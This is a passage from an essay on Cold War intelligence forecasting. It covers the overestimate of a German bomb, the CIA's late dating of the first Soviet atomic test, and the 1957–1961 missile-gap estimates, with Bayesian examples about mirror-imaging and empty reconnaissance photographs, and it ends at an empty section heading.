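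Alarm about a German bomb peaked in 1942, although much of the information was older. Houghton attributes the timing to research in American laboratories. In the first half of that year, researchers calculated that a bomb would need less material and do more damage than they had thought. They assumed that the Germans were learning the same things, so each American success made a German bomb seem closer. Meanwhile the German project was shrinking. In June 1942 its scientists decided that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors. Heisenberg later estimated that German nuclear research cost about 5 million marks in total, compared with perhaps 200 or 300 million for rockets.

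The lack of news from Germany did not calm the Americans. Bush looked for German bomb plants by searching for unusual electricity supplies, but by September 1942 he admitted that this wasn't working. Allied spies reported a good deal about German rockets and very little about uranium, which American officials took as a sign that the uranium project was better guarded. German journals were still publishing articles on atomic physics and isotope separation, subjects that American censors had banned at home, but the officials decided that the articles were a trick. By Bayes' rule, though, an analyst who would have taken the absence of such articles as evidence of a bomb project has to take their publication as evidence against one.

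British intelligence grew less worried about a German bomb before the Americans did. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist on the British bomb project, checked the lecture lists that German universities still published and found that most of the physicists were teaching their usual courses. By early 1944 British officials had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb. The Americans were still worried enough to give Geiger counters to some of the officers who landed in Normandy that June.

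By then Brigadier General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had also taken charge of atomic intelligence. Groves knew that the Germans might not follow the American route, and feared they would find a simpler one. Robert Oppenheimer, his scientific chief, warned that they might separate isotopes in a "kitchen sink". Groves also expected them to make plutonium faster by ignoring radiation safety and using Jewish prisoners as labour. He was trying to avoid mirror-imaging, but because he rated the Germans so highly, nearly every difference he imagined would have made them quicker, which made the estimate more alarming.

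Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists under Groves's direction, settled the question by searching for evidence in Europe. It followed the Allied armies into Italy in December 1943, where it found little of significance, and then into France. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had been teaching, and found papers that German scientists had left behind when they fled. The papers showed that Germany had not achieved a chain reaction and had no plant making material for a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific chief, and his colleagues concluded that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended, and Groves's organization convinced Washington.

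The scientists of 1942 were wrong about when Germany could build a bomb, but racing to build one first was still a sensible precaution against the worst case. Urey and Compton erred by presenting that worst case, which relied on a guess about Germany's head start, as what a reasonable person should expect.

### The estimates of 1946 to 1949

Alsos had found its answer by searching captured German offices, which was impossible in the Soviet Union. The American government also broke up Groves's intelligence team after the war and scattered its work among several agencies. Officials were in no hurry to rebuild the team because they thought they had years to spare. Houghton calls this a vicious cycle, in which poor intelligence produced reassuring estimates, which removed the reason to improve the intelligence.

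Some Americans also used Germany's failure to judge the Soviet Union's prospects. During the war, American scientists had worried that a dictatorship would advance a bomb project faster than a democracy would. Afterwards, some of them decided that Germany had failed because dictatorship stifles science, and expected the Soviet system to do the same. Groves thought the Soviet Union could not manufacture a bomb in less than 20 years, because he knew how much industry the American bomb had required and had seen industrial Germany fail.

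The official estimates were less extreme. They came at first from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the CIA when the agency was founded in 1947. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the wording from one estimate to the next.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
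| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these projections. Steury observes that they had become more precise but less accurate.

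In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Harry Truman, the CIA's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, acknowledged that the agency still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project the available information forward. In the June 1947 report, analysts judged that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor, like the one Enrico Fermi's team had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans tested their first bomb 31 months later, in July 1945. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

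Steury thinks that American experience did not provide a valid timeline, because the Soviets had help from spies, published American reports and German scientists, and knew that a bomb would work. However, the American timeline closely fit the last stage of the Soviet work, from first reactor to first test. The Americans took two years, seven months and two weeks to complete this stage. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, six months before the analysts thought. Adding the American interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. Perhaps the help from spies roughly made up for poorer ore and a country wrecked by war.

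So the "lower limit" was wrong mainly because the starting date was wrong. Finding the right date may not have required spies. TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a later RAND study, based mostly on open sources, which found that the Soviets had begun atomic work at about the same time as the Americans and continued it through most of the war. The RAND researchers thought the real surprise was that the Soviet bomb had taken so long.

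The three extra years between mid-1950 and mid-1953 came from the allowance for Soviet ability. Hillenkoetter's 1948 memorandum supported the later date with a report that in the summer of 1947 "the highest Soviet authority", evidently Stalin, was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. This is weaker evidence of slow work than it sounds, because a dictator who badly wants a bomb is likely to find progress too slow however fast the work is going.

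### Uranium ore and distilled calcium

Analysts based most of the allowance on uranium ore because Soviet security left them little else to work with, and ore seemed measurable from prewar geological surveys. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, containing at least 50 percent uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 percent. American and British officials had bought up foreign supplies, and the West had restricted exports of equipment that could help a uranium plant. Analysts came to believe that the shortage cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from spies or German scientists. British intelligence reasoned similarly and forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

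The US government treated the effects of its own actions as evidence about the Soviet programme, a danger described in section 2. In a March 1948 report, the CIA assumed that the export controls were working and inferred that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment. The officers who tracked the Soviet programme had helped to arrange some of those controls. One of them, Henry Lowenhaupt, later admitted that nobody knew how much the controls had slowed the Soviets, if at all.

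Evidence against the shortage began to arrive in December 1946, when a chemical engineer from a former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, walked into an American office in Berlin. He reported that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a participant's 1973 memoir, recounts that within weeks other sources put the Soviet order at 30 tons a month, distilled to unusual purity. American industry used three to five tons a year outside atomic work. Very pure calcium turns uranium compounds into uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make about 60 tons of metal. By the end of 1947 an American laboratory had tested samples and found them adequate for a reactor. A CIA source had also produced a shipping document for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow,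 where captured letters and a German physicist's account had already placed a uranium factory.

In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. But they added that a project of this size "cannot be supported" by the uranium they believed the Soviets had, and they trusted their ore estimate over the calcium evidence. They might have asked instead why Soviet planners, who knew their own uranium supply much better than the CIA did, would order calcium for uranium they didn't have. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

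Burr (2009), the editor of a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, writes that ORE failed to consider the calcium reports. Lowenhaupt's account suggests that the nuclear specialists did use them but gave them too little weight. By mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate put the likely supply at 850 tons and the possible maximum at 1,320. The specialists noted the conflict and estimated a programme small enough to fit the ore supply. In 1948 American and British officers had taken the calcium seriously enough to plan for an agent to contaminate it with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons, so that uranium made with it would ruin a Soviet reactor. Distillation at Bitterfeld then stopped for a year, the agent refused for fear of getting caught, and the Soviet test made the plan pointless.

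Lowenhaupt blamed "hubris" for the mistake. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted hard geological data over reports from spies, but these analysts spent years checking the spies' reports against factory records and chemical tests. A simpler explanation is that they had started by assuming that the supply of ore determined how soon the Soviets could build a bomb, and so tried to explain the calcium in a way that fit this assumption. They could revise their estimate of the ore without questioning the assumption. In 1948 the CIA decided that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought and raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could build by 1955, but it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

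The purity of the calcium was another clue. Graphite reactors need extremely pure uranium, much purer than heavy-water reactors do. The Soviet specifications were strict enough for a graphite reactor, yet nobody concluded that the first Soviet reactor would be one. Lowenhaupt thought this was because the Americans, having learned to make very pure uranium, had also used it in their own heavy-water research reactor and assumed that the Soviets might do the same.

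This is a clear case of mirror-imaging, and the likelihood ratio from section 1 shows how much it can distort an estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks that a graphite programme would demand such purity 95 percent of the time. If he expects the Soviets to follow American habits, he might put the figure for a heavy-water programme at 90 percent. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the specifications are almost no evidence for graphite. If he instead expects engineers short of time to avoid purity they don't need, he might put the heavy-water figure at 20 percent. The ratio is then 4.75, and the same specifications are strong evidence for graphite.

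The distinction affected the estimated date of the first Soviet bomb. In a note attached to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that the agencies now had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme but had not heard even low-grade rumours of reactor-grade graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951, though Arneson acknowledged that a graphite reactor could not be ruled out. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the head of the Soviet programme, Igor Kurchatov, had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker. American intelligence had therefore based its date partly on the slower of two Soviet programmes.

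Arneson also reported signs that the Soviets had finished a plant that looked designed to extract plutonium, the last major step before building a bomb. But he cautioned that the agencies might have misread the evidence. He also offered a less alarming explanation, again based on American experience, that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, "as we did during the war".

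### Who knew what

A small Nuclear Energy Group inside ORE, staffed largely by physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, was responsible for analyzing the Soviet bomb program. The law restricted much atomic information to people with a special clearance. Other ORE analysts wrote about Soviet intentions, the blockade of Berlin and the chance of a communist victory in Italy. They had reason to think these subjects were more urgent, and they judged correctly that Moscow was unlikely to attack the West. Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the atomic bomb. The single paragraph of October 1946 appeared in a broader estimate of Soviet weapons.

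In early 1949 a committee investigating the CIA criticized ORE for a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence. The CIA created a separate Office of Scientific Intelligence that January, too late to change much before the test. After the test the head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained to Hillenkoetter of "almost total failure". He particularly blamed the ore estimates, which he said rested entirely on geological reasoning. Analysts in the rest of the office had little part in scientific work and adopted the specialists' date, so nobody outside the small group was likely to ask how the ore figure and the calcium figure could both be right. The evidence doesn't support the stronger charge that the specialists hid what they knew.

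The American government learned of the test from a detection system that did not depend on forecasts. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a way to detect foreign explosions because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower gave the job to the air force, and by spring 1949 its aircraft were routinely collecting air samples. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* credits the early tracking of German scientists in the Soviet Union with encouraging the air force to start watching for a test two years before anyone expected one.

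An atomic explosion in the open air leaves radioactive particles that winds carry for thousands of miles. On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska caught some on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. The air force sent more flights, the British flew their own, and the navy tested rainwater that it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. Because fission products decay at known rates, chemists could tell from the mixture that the particles were at most about a month old. They also identified the explosive as plutonium. Meteorologists traced the winds back to a test in Asia during the last days of August.

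Six days after that first flight, Hillenkoetter told Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific and listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause, according to the History News Network's notice of newly released documents (2019). Yet on 20 September, ORE analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. Burr sees the paper as a sign of how far ORE had drifted from scientific intelligence. Secrecy probably contributed, because few people without special clearance knew the detection system existed.

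### How bad was the estimate?

Hillenkoetter defended the estimate before Congress's atomic energy committee on 17 October. He said the error was only "a few months" and that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise. His claim was defensible if measured from mid-1950, because the test came about ten months before that date. The analysts had also warned in 1946 that any attempt to estimate Soviet production over the coming decade was "at best educated guesswork". Representative Chester Holifield reminded his colleagues that nobody can order intelligence from Russia the way one orders groceries.

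The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, replied by reading out the estimate of mid-1953, which was wrong by nearly four years. Hillenkoetter's defence also confuses a central forecast with an earliest possible date. A central forecast that misses by ten months may be a good one, because some error is expected. But in 1948 Hillenkoetter had called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". The Soviet test came ten months before that, which shows that the analysts' range was too narrow and that they were much too sure of their assumptions about ore and reactors.

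The earlier date, mid-1950, might still have been useful if officials had prepared for it. Arneson noted that military planners did use the estimates and that this made it important to err on the side of safety, so some of them must have seen the earlier date. Most officials, however, remembered 1953. Houghton describes the consensus in Washington as an "earliest probable date" of 1953, which combines the two dates. Readers understandably confused them, since 1953 appeared beside the words "most probable" and mid-1950 beside "remotely possible".

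The analysts also did not say how likely the early date was, so planners could not weigh it against the consequences of being unprepared. "Remotely possible" might mean 10 percent or one in a thousand. The estimates did not tie any decision to the date either, so nobody had to act by 1949 to be ready by 1950. The obvious response to the warning would have been to build up atomic intelligence, but the officials who could have done this were relying on the later date to judge how much time they had.

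The Soviet test changed plans at once. In April 1950 an interagency report known as NSC 68 called for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet bomb. Some estimates also began to overstate the threat. Within two weeks of Truman's announcement, air force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return home. Burr points out that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin producing them in quantity until 1953.

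## Agencies bargaining over one number: the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet atomic bomb came years earlier than American analysts had forecast, but the agencies then overestimated the Soviet force of missiles that could carry such bombs. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can take a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and in the 1950s no defence could stop one in flight. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of ICBMs and the United States only a few dozen, a difference known as the "missile gap".

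The number of Soviet ICBMs mattered because Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, kept its aircraft on poorly protected bases. A large enough Soviet salvo could destroy the bombers on the ground and leave Soviet leaders free to attack or to threaten an attack. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that a government commission had warned of a "year of maximum danger", which he believed was 1961. The Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers in mid-1961.

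### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

The first alarming figure, 500, came from an earlier scare about bombers, which Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. At Moscow's Aviation Day in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison long-range bombers flying past in three formations. Air Force analysts supposed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. They estimated the factory's floor space from wartime German photographs, assumed that output would grow as it did in American aircraft plants, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. They arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also found that the Soviets would need roughly 500 to hit all their presumed targets, so the two figures seemed to confirm each other.

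The attachés may have counted some aircraft more than once. The historian Timothy Naftali said at the JFK Library that the Soviets had flown the same bombers around in a long loop, though Kaplan's chapter describes this as an unconfirmed theory.

CIA economists under Edward Proctor used factory markings, which they knew well, to challenge the official estimate of Bison production. The tail numbers on photographed Bisons ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built the bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed, and that production was therefore about half the official figure. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

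Sputnik led analysts to drop their high projections of Soviet bomber numbers and decide that the Soviets had put their effort into missiles instead. In November 1957 the agencies wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. A special estimate that December moved the date up to between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 internal review in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

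Kaplan thinks that Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" in its estimate and kept the number. The switch had some logic, because a country that stops building bombers may well be saving its money for missiles. But analysts had treated evidence that the Soviets were building fewer bombers than expected as a reason to expect more missiles. They kept assuming that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States, despite the evidence against it.

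### What the analysts counted

The agencies knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests. A radar in Turkey tracked launches, and the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, photographed the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. By 1960 analysts had recorded 25 ICBM firings to ranges of 3,500 nautical miles or more. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which gives this count, also reports that an "exhaustive re-examination" had established no production rate and identified no operational launching site apart from the test range.

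The agencies had to infer missile deployment from tests. They believed the Soviets were mass-producing the missile because more than two years had passed since its first test, most tests had succeeded, and testing had sped up since early 1959. This evidence made it easier to believe the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted of mass production that year.

An annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) shows how the analysts turned this belief into a number. They estimated that one large factory, which they had not yet identified, could be producing 10 to 15 missiles a month after 18 months. It would have built 200 to 300 by mid-1961, leaving 125 to 200 for the operational force after subtracting those used for tests and space launches.

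The analysts also asked how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. The foreword to NIE 11-8-59 (published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*) calls the judgment of Soviet goals the critical feature of the estimate. The analysts calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging SAC's bases. Only a crash programme could produce that many, and they saw no sign of one. They judged that Soviet leaders wanted a smaller force, large enough to deter an attack or to strike first if war seemed imminent.

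These calculations depended on how much damage Soviet planners would consider enough. Nobody in Washington knew, and in 1961 the CIA's drafters acknowledged that they had used American criteria. This was mirror-imaging, as in the estimates of the Soviet bomb, but here it concerned what another government wanted. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts also interpreted the ground-force cuts in Khrushchev's military reforms as preparation for an all-out drive for long-range bombers and missiles.

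### Settling on 140 to 200

Proctor, on loan from the CIA's economic staff, drafted most of NIE 11-8-59. A panel of outside missile experts had met in August 1959 to advise Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence. The panel had expected the Soviets to fire 20 to 30 more ICBMs between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August they had fired only 15. The experts concluded that the programme was "deliberate", and the agencies gave up the idea that it was a crash effort.

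The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 9 February 1960, agreeing on 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. According to the history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, also in Bird and Bird, the low end of the range was the output of one factory and the high end the output of two.

Each agency then chose its place in the range. Army and Navy intelligence chose about 140. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Joint Staff's intelligence director leaned toward 200, reasoning that Soviet planners would find the advantages worth the extra effort. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, also leaned toward the top. All agreed that more than 200 was unlikely, and none proposed fewer than 140. The range therefore reflected the agencies' disagreement with one another, which was much smaller than their error.

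Walsh dissented from the projections for later years. His figures were higher because he believed that the Soviets sought "decisive military superiority" and would build more than a deterrent force, and that the missile was more accurate and reliable than the majority thought. He also denied that cost would hold the Soviets back. The full text of the estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), covers cost in an annex on missile production, launching facilities and personnel.

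By the next estimate, in August 1960, the agencies could no longer agree on a range, and Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes. The drafters described three illustrative Soviet programmes. Dulles chose programme A, the Air Force programme B, and the Army and Navy programme C. The intelligence directors of the State Department and the Joint Staff, and the Defense Secretary's assistant for special operations, placed the Soviet effort between A and B, toward the high side through 1961. The State Department's published text, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, gives the mid-1963 totals for A, B and C as 400, 700 and 200. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the mid-1961 totals as 150, 200 and 50.

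The table compares these projections of operational launchers with the number that analysts established later in the 1960s.

| Estimate | Agency | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | CIA (main text) | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| | Army and Navy | 35 | about 140 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
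| | Air Force | 35 | 200 | – | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50 | 125 | 200 |
| June 1961 | CIA (main text) | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| | Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | CIA (main text) | – | 10–25 | – | – |
| **Actual launchers** | | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

Kaplan places the Army and Navy's series of 50, 125 and 200 in the February 1960 estimate, but the documents show that the two services then still accepted about 140 for mid-1961 and did not dissent until August.

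The August drafters judged that programme B would let the Soviets severely damage most of SAC's bases in one salvo by about mid-1961, and that programme A would let them do so late that year. Programme C would threaten only American cities in 1961. An official who believed the Army and Navy's estimate therefore had no reason to rush new bombers and missiles into service to protect SAC.

### Budgets and estimates

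The services' estimates matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more long-range bombers and missiles, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and from August 1960 they gave the lowest. The forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers in NIE 11-8-59 show the same pattern. For mid-1964, the Air Force expected 200, the Army 75 and the majority 120.

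National Security Council directives encouraged this by making the services responsible for military intelligence and, until the directives were revised, largely confining the CIA to economic and scientific subjects. The CIA got into the bomber dispute partly because Proctor's economists had the job of estimating Soviet military spending.

Some officers made stronger claims than their own headquarters would. Kaplan describes briefings in which SAC's intelligence staff claimed that Soviet ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Contractors had an interest too. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Dulles had an interagency committee look into the claim. It found no supporting evidence and thought Lanphier's sources had probably counted tests of shorter-range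 missiles. Symington kept warning of a gap. He, other critics in Congress and the analysts at RAND heard mainly the Air Force's figures. RAND stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958.

But service interests explain the differences between agencies better than they explain the error the agencies shared. In February 1960 the Army and Navy, which gained nothing from a Soviet missile build-up, still forecast 35 times the actual number of Soviet missiles for mid-1961. The State Department bought no missiles, yet in June 1961 its intelligence bureau put the current force at 75 to 125, above the CIA's figure and close to the Air Force's. The bureau's director, Roger Hilsman, also wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could have, which he put at 200. He labelled this separately from the probable force so that readers could plan for the worst case without mistaking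 it for a forecast.

In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that the majority had dismissed the direct evidence as insufficient, even though much of it was negative. Analysts had looked for launch sites, training and production, and had found hardly any. He thought that ignoring this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although the Army stood to gain from his argument.

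### The case that the estimates were reasonable

Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, gave the CIA's own defence in the 1968 review. He conceded that the estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects. But he argued that they had contributed to the missile gap crisis without causing it, because the Soviet successes of 1957 had alarmed everyone and other people had made the public comparisons with American programmes. He also argued that the analysts would have preferred not to forecast numbers at all, but defence planners needed them, and that the analysts had consulted 40 outside advisers in 1958 and 1959, shared their evidence among the agencies and invited dissent.

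Sherman Kent, who ran the Board of National Estimates, had made the same complaint in February 1961, in a draft briefing note that Stoertz found and attached. Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the analysts could have waited for better information if the weapon had been less important.

Soviet actions also support this defence. Stoertz's review dates the decision to deploy only a small force of the first ICBM to 1958. If so, no spy could have reported it when the agencies wrote their first forecast of 500 missiles. Khrushchev was also deliberately bluffing, and the historian John Prados said at the JFK Library that he had help from William Whalen, an American army officer who spied for Moscow. Whalen had access to the estimates, so Khrushchev could learn what the Americans believed. Naftali asked how a president could safely call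 a rival's bluff over Berlin without firm intelligence.

The defence is convincing for 1957 but much less so for 1960. By then the Soviets had made their decision, and there were clues to it. The analysts knew that the missile, later called the SS-6, was roughly twice as bulky as Atlas, had to be moved by rail, and used fuel that couldn't stay in its tanks for long. They could have listed a separate hypothesis, that the Soviets would test this awkward missile, build a handful and wait for a better one. Neither the CIA's programme A nor the Air Force's programme B included it.

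Comparison with American experience, which had misled the analysts of the Soviet bomb, led the missile analysts toward the right conclusion. American contractors told Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. Inlow worked out that the Soviets would need up to half a million construction workers and many factories to deploy 500 missiles. Such an effort would leave traces everywhere, and the analysts had found almost none.

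### Ninety-five suspected sites

On 29 January 1960, senators pressed Dulles on why the latest Soviet missile figures were lower than the previous year's. They suspected that officials had changed the measure to suit the administration. Dulles ordered a new review of the evidence. The Air Force had a closely held list of suspected launch sites and had briefed the other agencies on its conclusions without sharing the data. Colonel Earl McFarland, an Air Force officer who chaired the interagency missile committee, formally requested the material from his own service.

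A small working group drawn from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency (NSA) then went through the list. The NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by an analyst who joined the group's successor, recounts that the original group's brief April report named Tyuratam, the test range, as the only operational ICBM site. The group had examined about 95 locations. It considered four others possible sites and a dozen undetermined, and it judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. The head of the group took the result to Dulles. It contradicted a two-month-old estimate that the Soviets would have 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of the year.

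Every agency had this result when it gave its view in August, and their positions moved further apart. The Army and Navy cut their mid-1961 figure from about 140 to 50. The Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200, and its mid-1963 figure from 640 to 700. Dulles's 150 for mid-1961 was within the old range, and his 400 for mid-1963 was exactly the middle of the old range for that date. The drafters acknowledged in the text that they could not positively identify any operational launching site.

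The working group was also slightly wrong, because one of its four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, was an actual SS-6 site and the only place where the Soviets ever deployed the missile. Francis Gary Powers was due to photograph it from his U-2 on 1 May 1960, but the Soviets shot him down first, and flights over their territory ended.

### What an empty photograph is worth

The Air Force had a serious explanation for why the missile sites it expected had not been found. The Soviet Union was enormous, American cameras had covered only part of it, and the Soviets were good at hiding things. A failed search should change a belief more if the search was likely to find the object had it been there, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much.

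Suppose an analyst gives a 70 percent probability to ten hidden launch sites and 30 percent to just one. Cameras have photographed half of the territory where a site could be, and nobody has spotted one. Each site is equally likely to be anywhere, independently of the others. Let *c* be the share of territory photographed and *d* the chance that interpreters recognize a site in a photograph of it. The chance of missing any one site is then 1 − *cd*. The chance of missing all ten is (1 − *cd*)¹⁰, so

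posterior odds on ten sites = (70 ÷ 30) × (1 − *cd*)¹⁰ ÷ (1 − *cd*) = (70 ÷ 30) × (1 − *cd*)⁹

| Chance of recognizing a photographed site | Chance of missing one site | Likelihood ratio | Belief in ten sites after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.002 | about 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.075 | about 15% |
| 5% | 0.975 | 0.80 | about 65% |

If every photographed site is visible, the empty photographs make it very unlikely that ten sites exist, because missing all ten by luck is as improbable as tossing ten heads in a row. If the Soviets can hide 19 sites out of 20, the same photographs barely change the estimate. Two analysts who start from the same belief can therefore put the probability of ten sites at 0.5 percent and 65 percent, without either making a mistake in logic, because they disagree about Soviet camouflage.

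More photographs alone would not settle their dispute. Even if the cameras covered the whole country and found nothing, the analyst who thought interpreters could recognize only 5 percent of sites would still put the probability of ten sites at about 60 percent. To change this analyst's mind, interpreters would have to show that they can recognize launch sites, for example by finding some real ones.

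The result also depends on the assumption that sites are scattered independently. If the Soviets would build all ten sites in one region, a search of half the country is as likely to miss all ten as it is to miss a single site. Finding nothing then leaves the belief at 70 percent, even if the photographs reveal every site they cover. In June 1961 the Air Force argued that the Soviets would probably put several launch complexes in each deployment area.

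The Air Force never gave a figure for the chance of detection, but its dissent in the June 1961 annex implies a very low one. Its intelligence chief wrote that Americans could not expect to identify more than a small portion of the Soviet programme. He named six areas with reasonably good evidence of ICBMs and some 20 more under study. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, he added, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". By this reasoning, ruling out any number of sites would not lower the estimated total.

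### Satellites, an explosion and a spy

The photographs came from Corona, a secret CIA satellite programme that President Dwight Eisenhower had approved in February 1958. After a string of failures, a satellite returned the first usable film in August 1960, with more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and none gave direct evidence of deployed ICBMs. The next successful mission, in December, produced the first satellite coverage of an ICBM site, and the CIA's missile task force wrote its first satellite-based report on Plesetsk. But analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 complex until 1962. They had a substantial chance of missing a site even when it had been photographed, so the Air Force's doubts had some basis.

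In October 1960 a new missile exploded on its pad at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and a three-month halt in testing, and gradually worked out that the Soviets had been trying to launch a second type of ICBM. The new missile, the SS-7, used fuel that crews could store in its tanks, and it needed far less support equipment than the SS-6. Tests early in 1961 confirmed that it existed. This gave analysts a reason why the Soviets might have tested the SS-6 for years but deployed almost none.

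Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence made contact with the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met his handlers in April 1961. In a report dated 16 May, he said that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the missile gap was a hoax, because the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. The June 1961 estimate included a very similar report from an unnamed clandestine source in a footnote, but the report did not change the main figures.

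In June the main text put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. The drafters thought that the direct evidence supported a minimum of two to four complexes, probably with four or six launchers each, or 8 to 24 launchers in total. Most of the rest was an allowance for sites that American collectors had missed.

Clearer satellite pictures from June and July made most of the allowance unnecessary. Interpreters identified two ICBM complexes, one of them at Yur'ya, northeast of Moscow, and found that other suspected sites were either not missile sites or in an early stage of construction. They could evidently recognize a launch complex when satellites photographed one. Anyone who still believed in dozens of hidden launchers had to explain why the Soviets had concealed those but not the others.

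The outside panel met again in early September and found no more than 25 operational pads. On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers and expected little increase in the months ahead. In the text the State Department has published, they judged the Soviet force a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. The Air Force dissented again, predicting that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap.

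### Why the correction took more than a year

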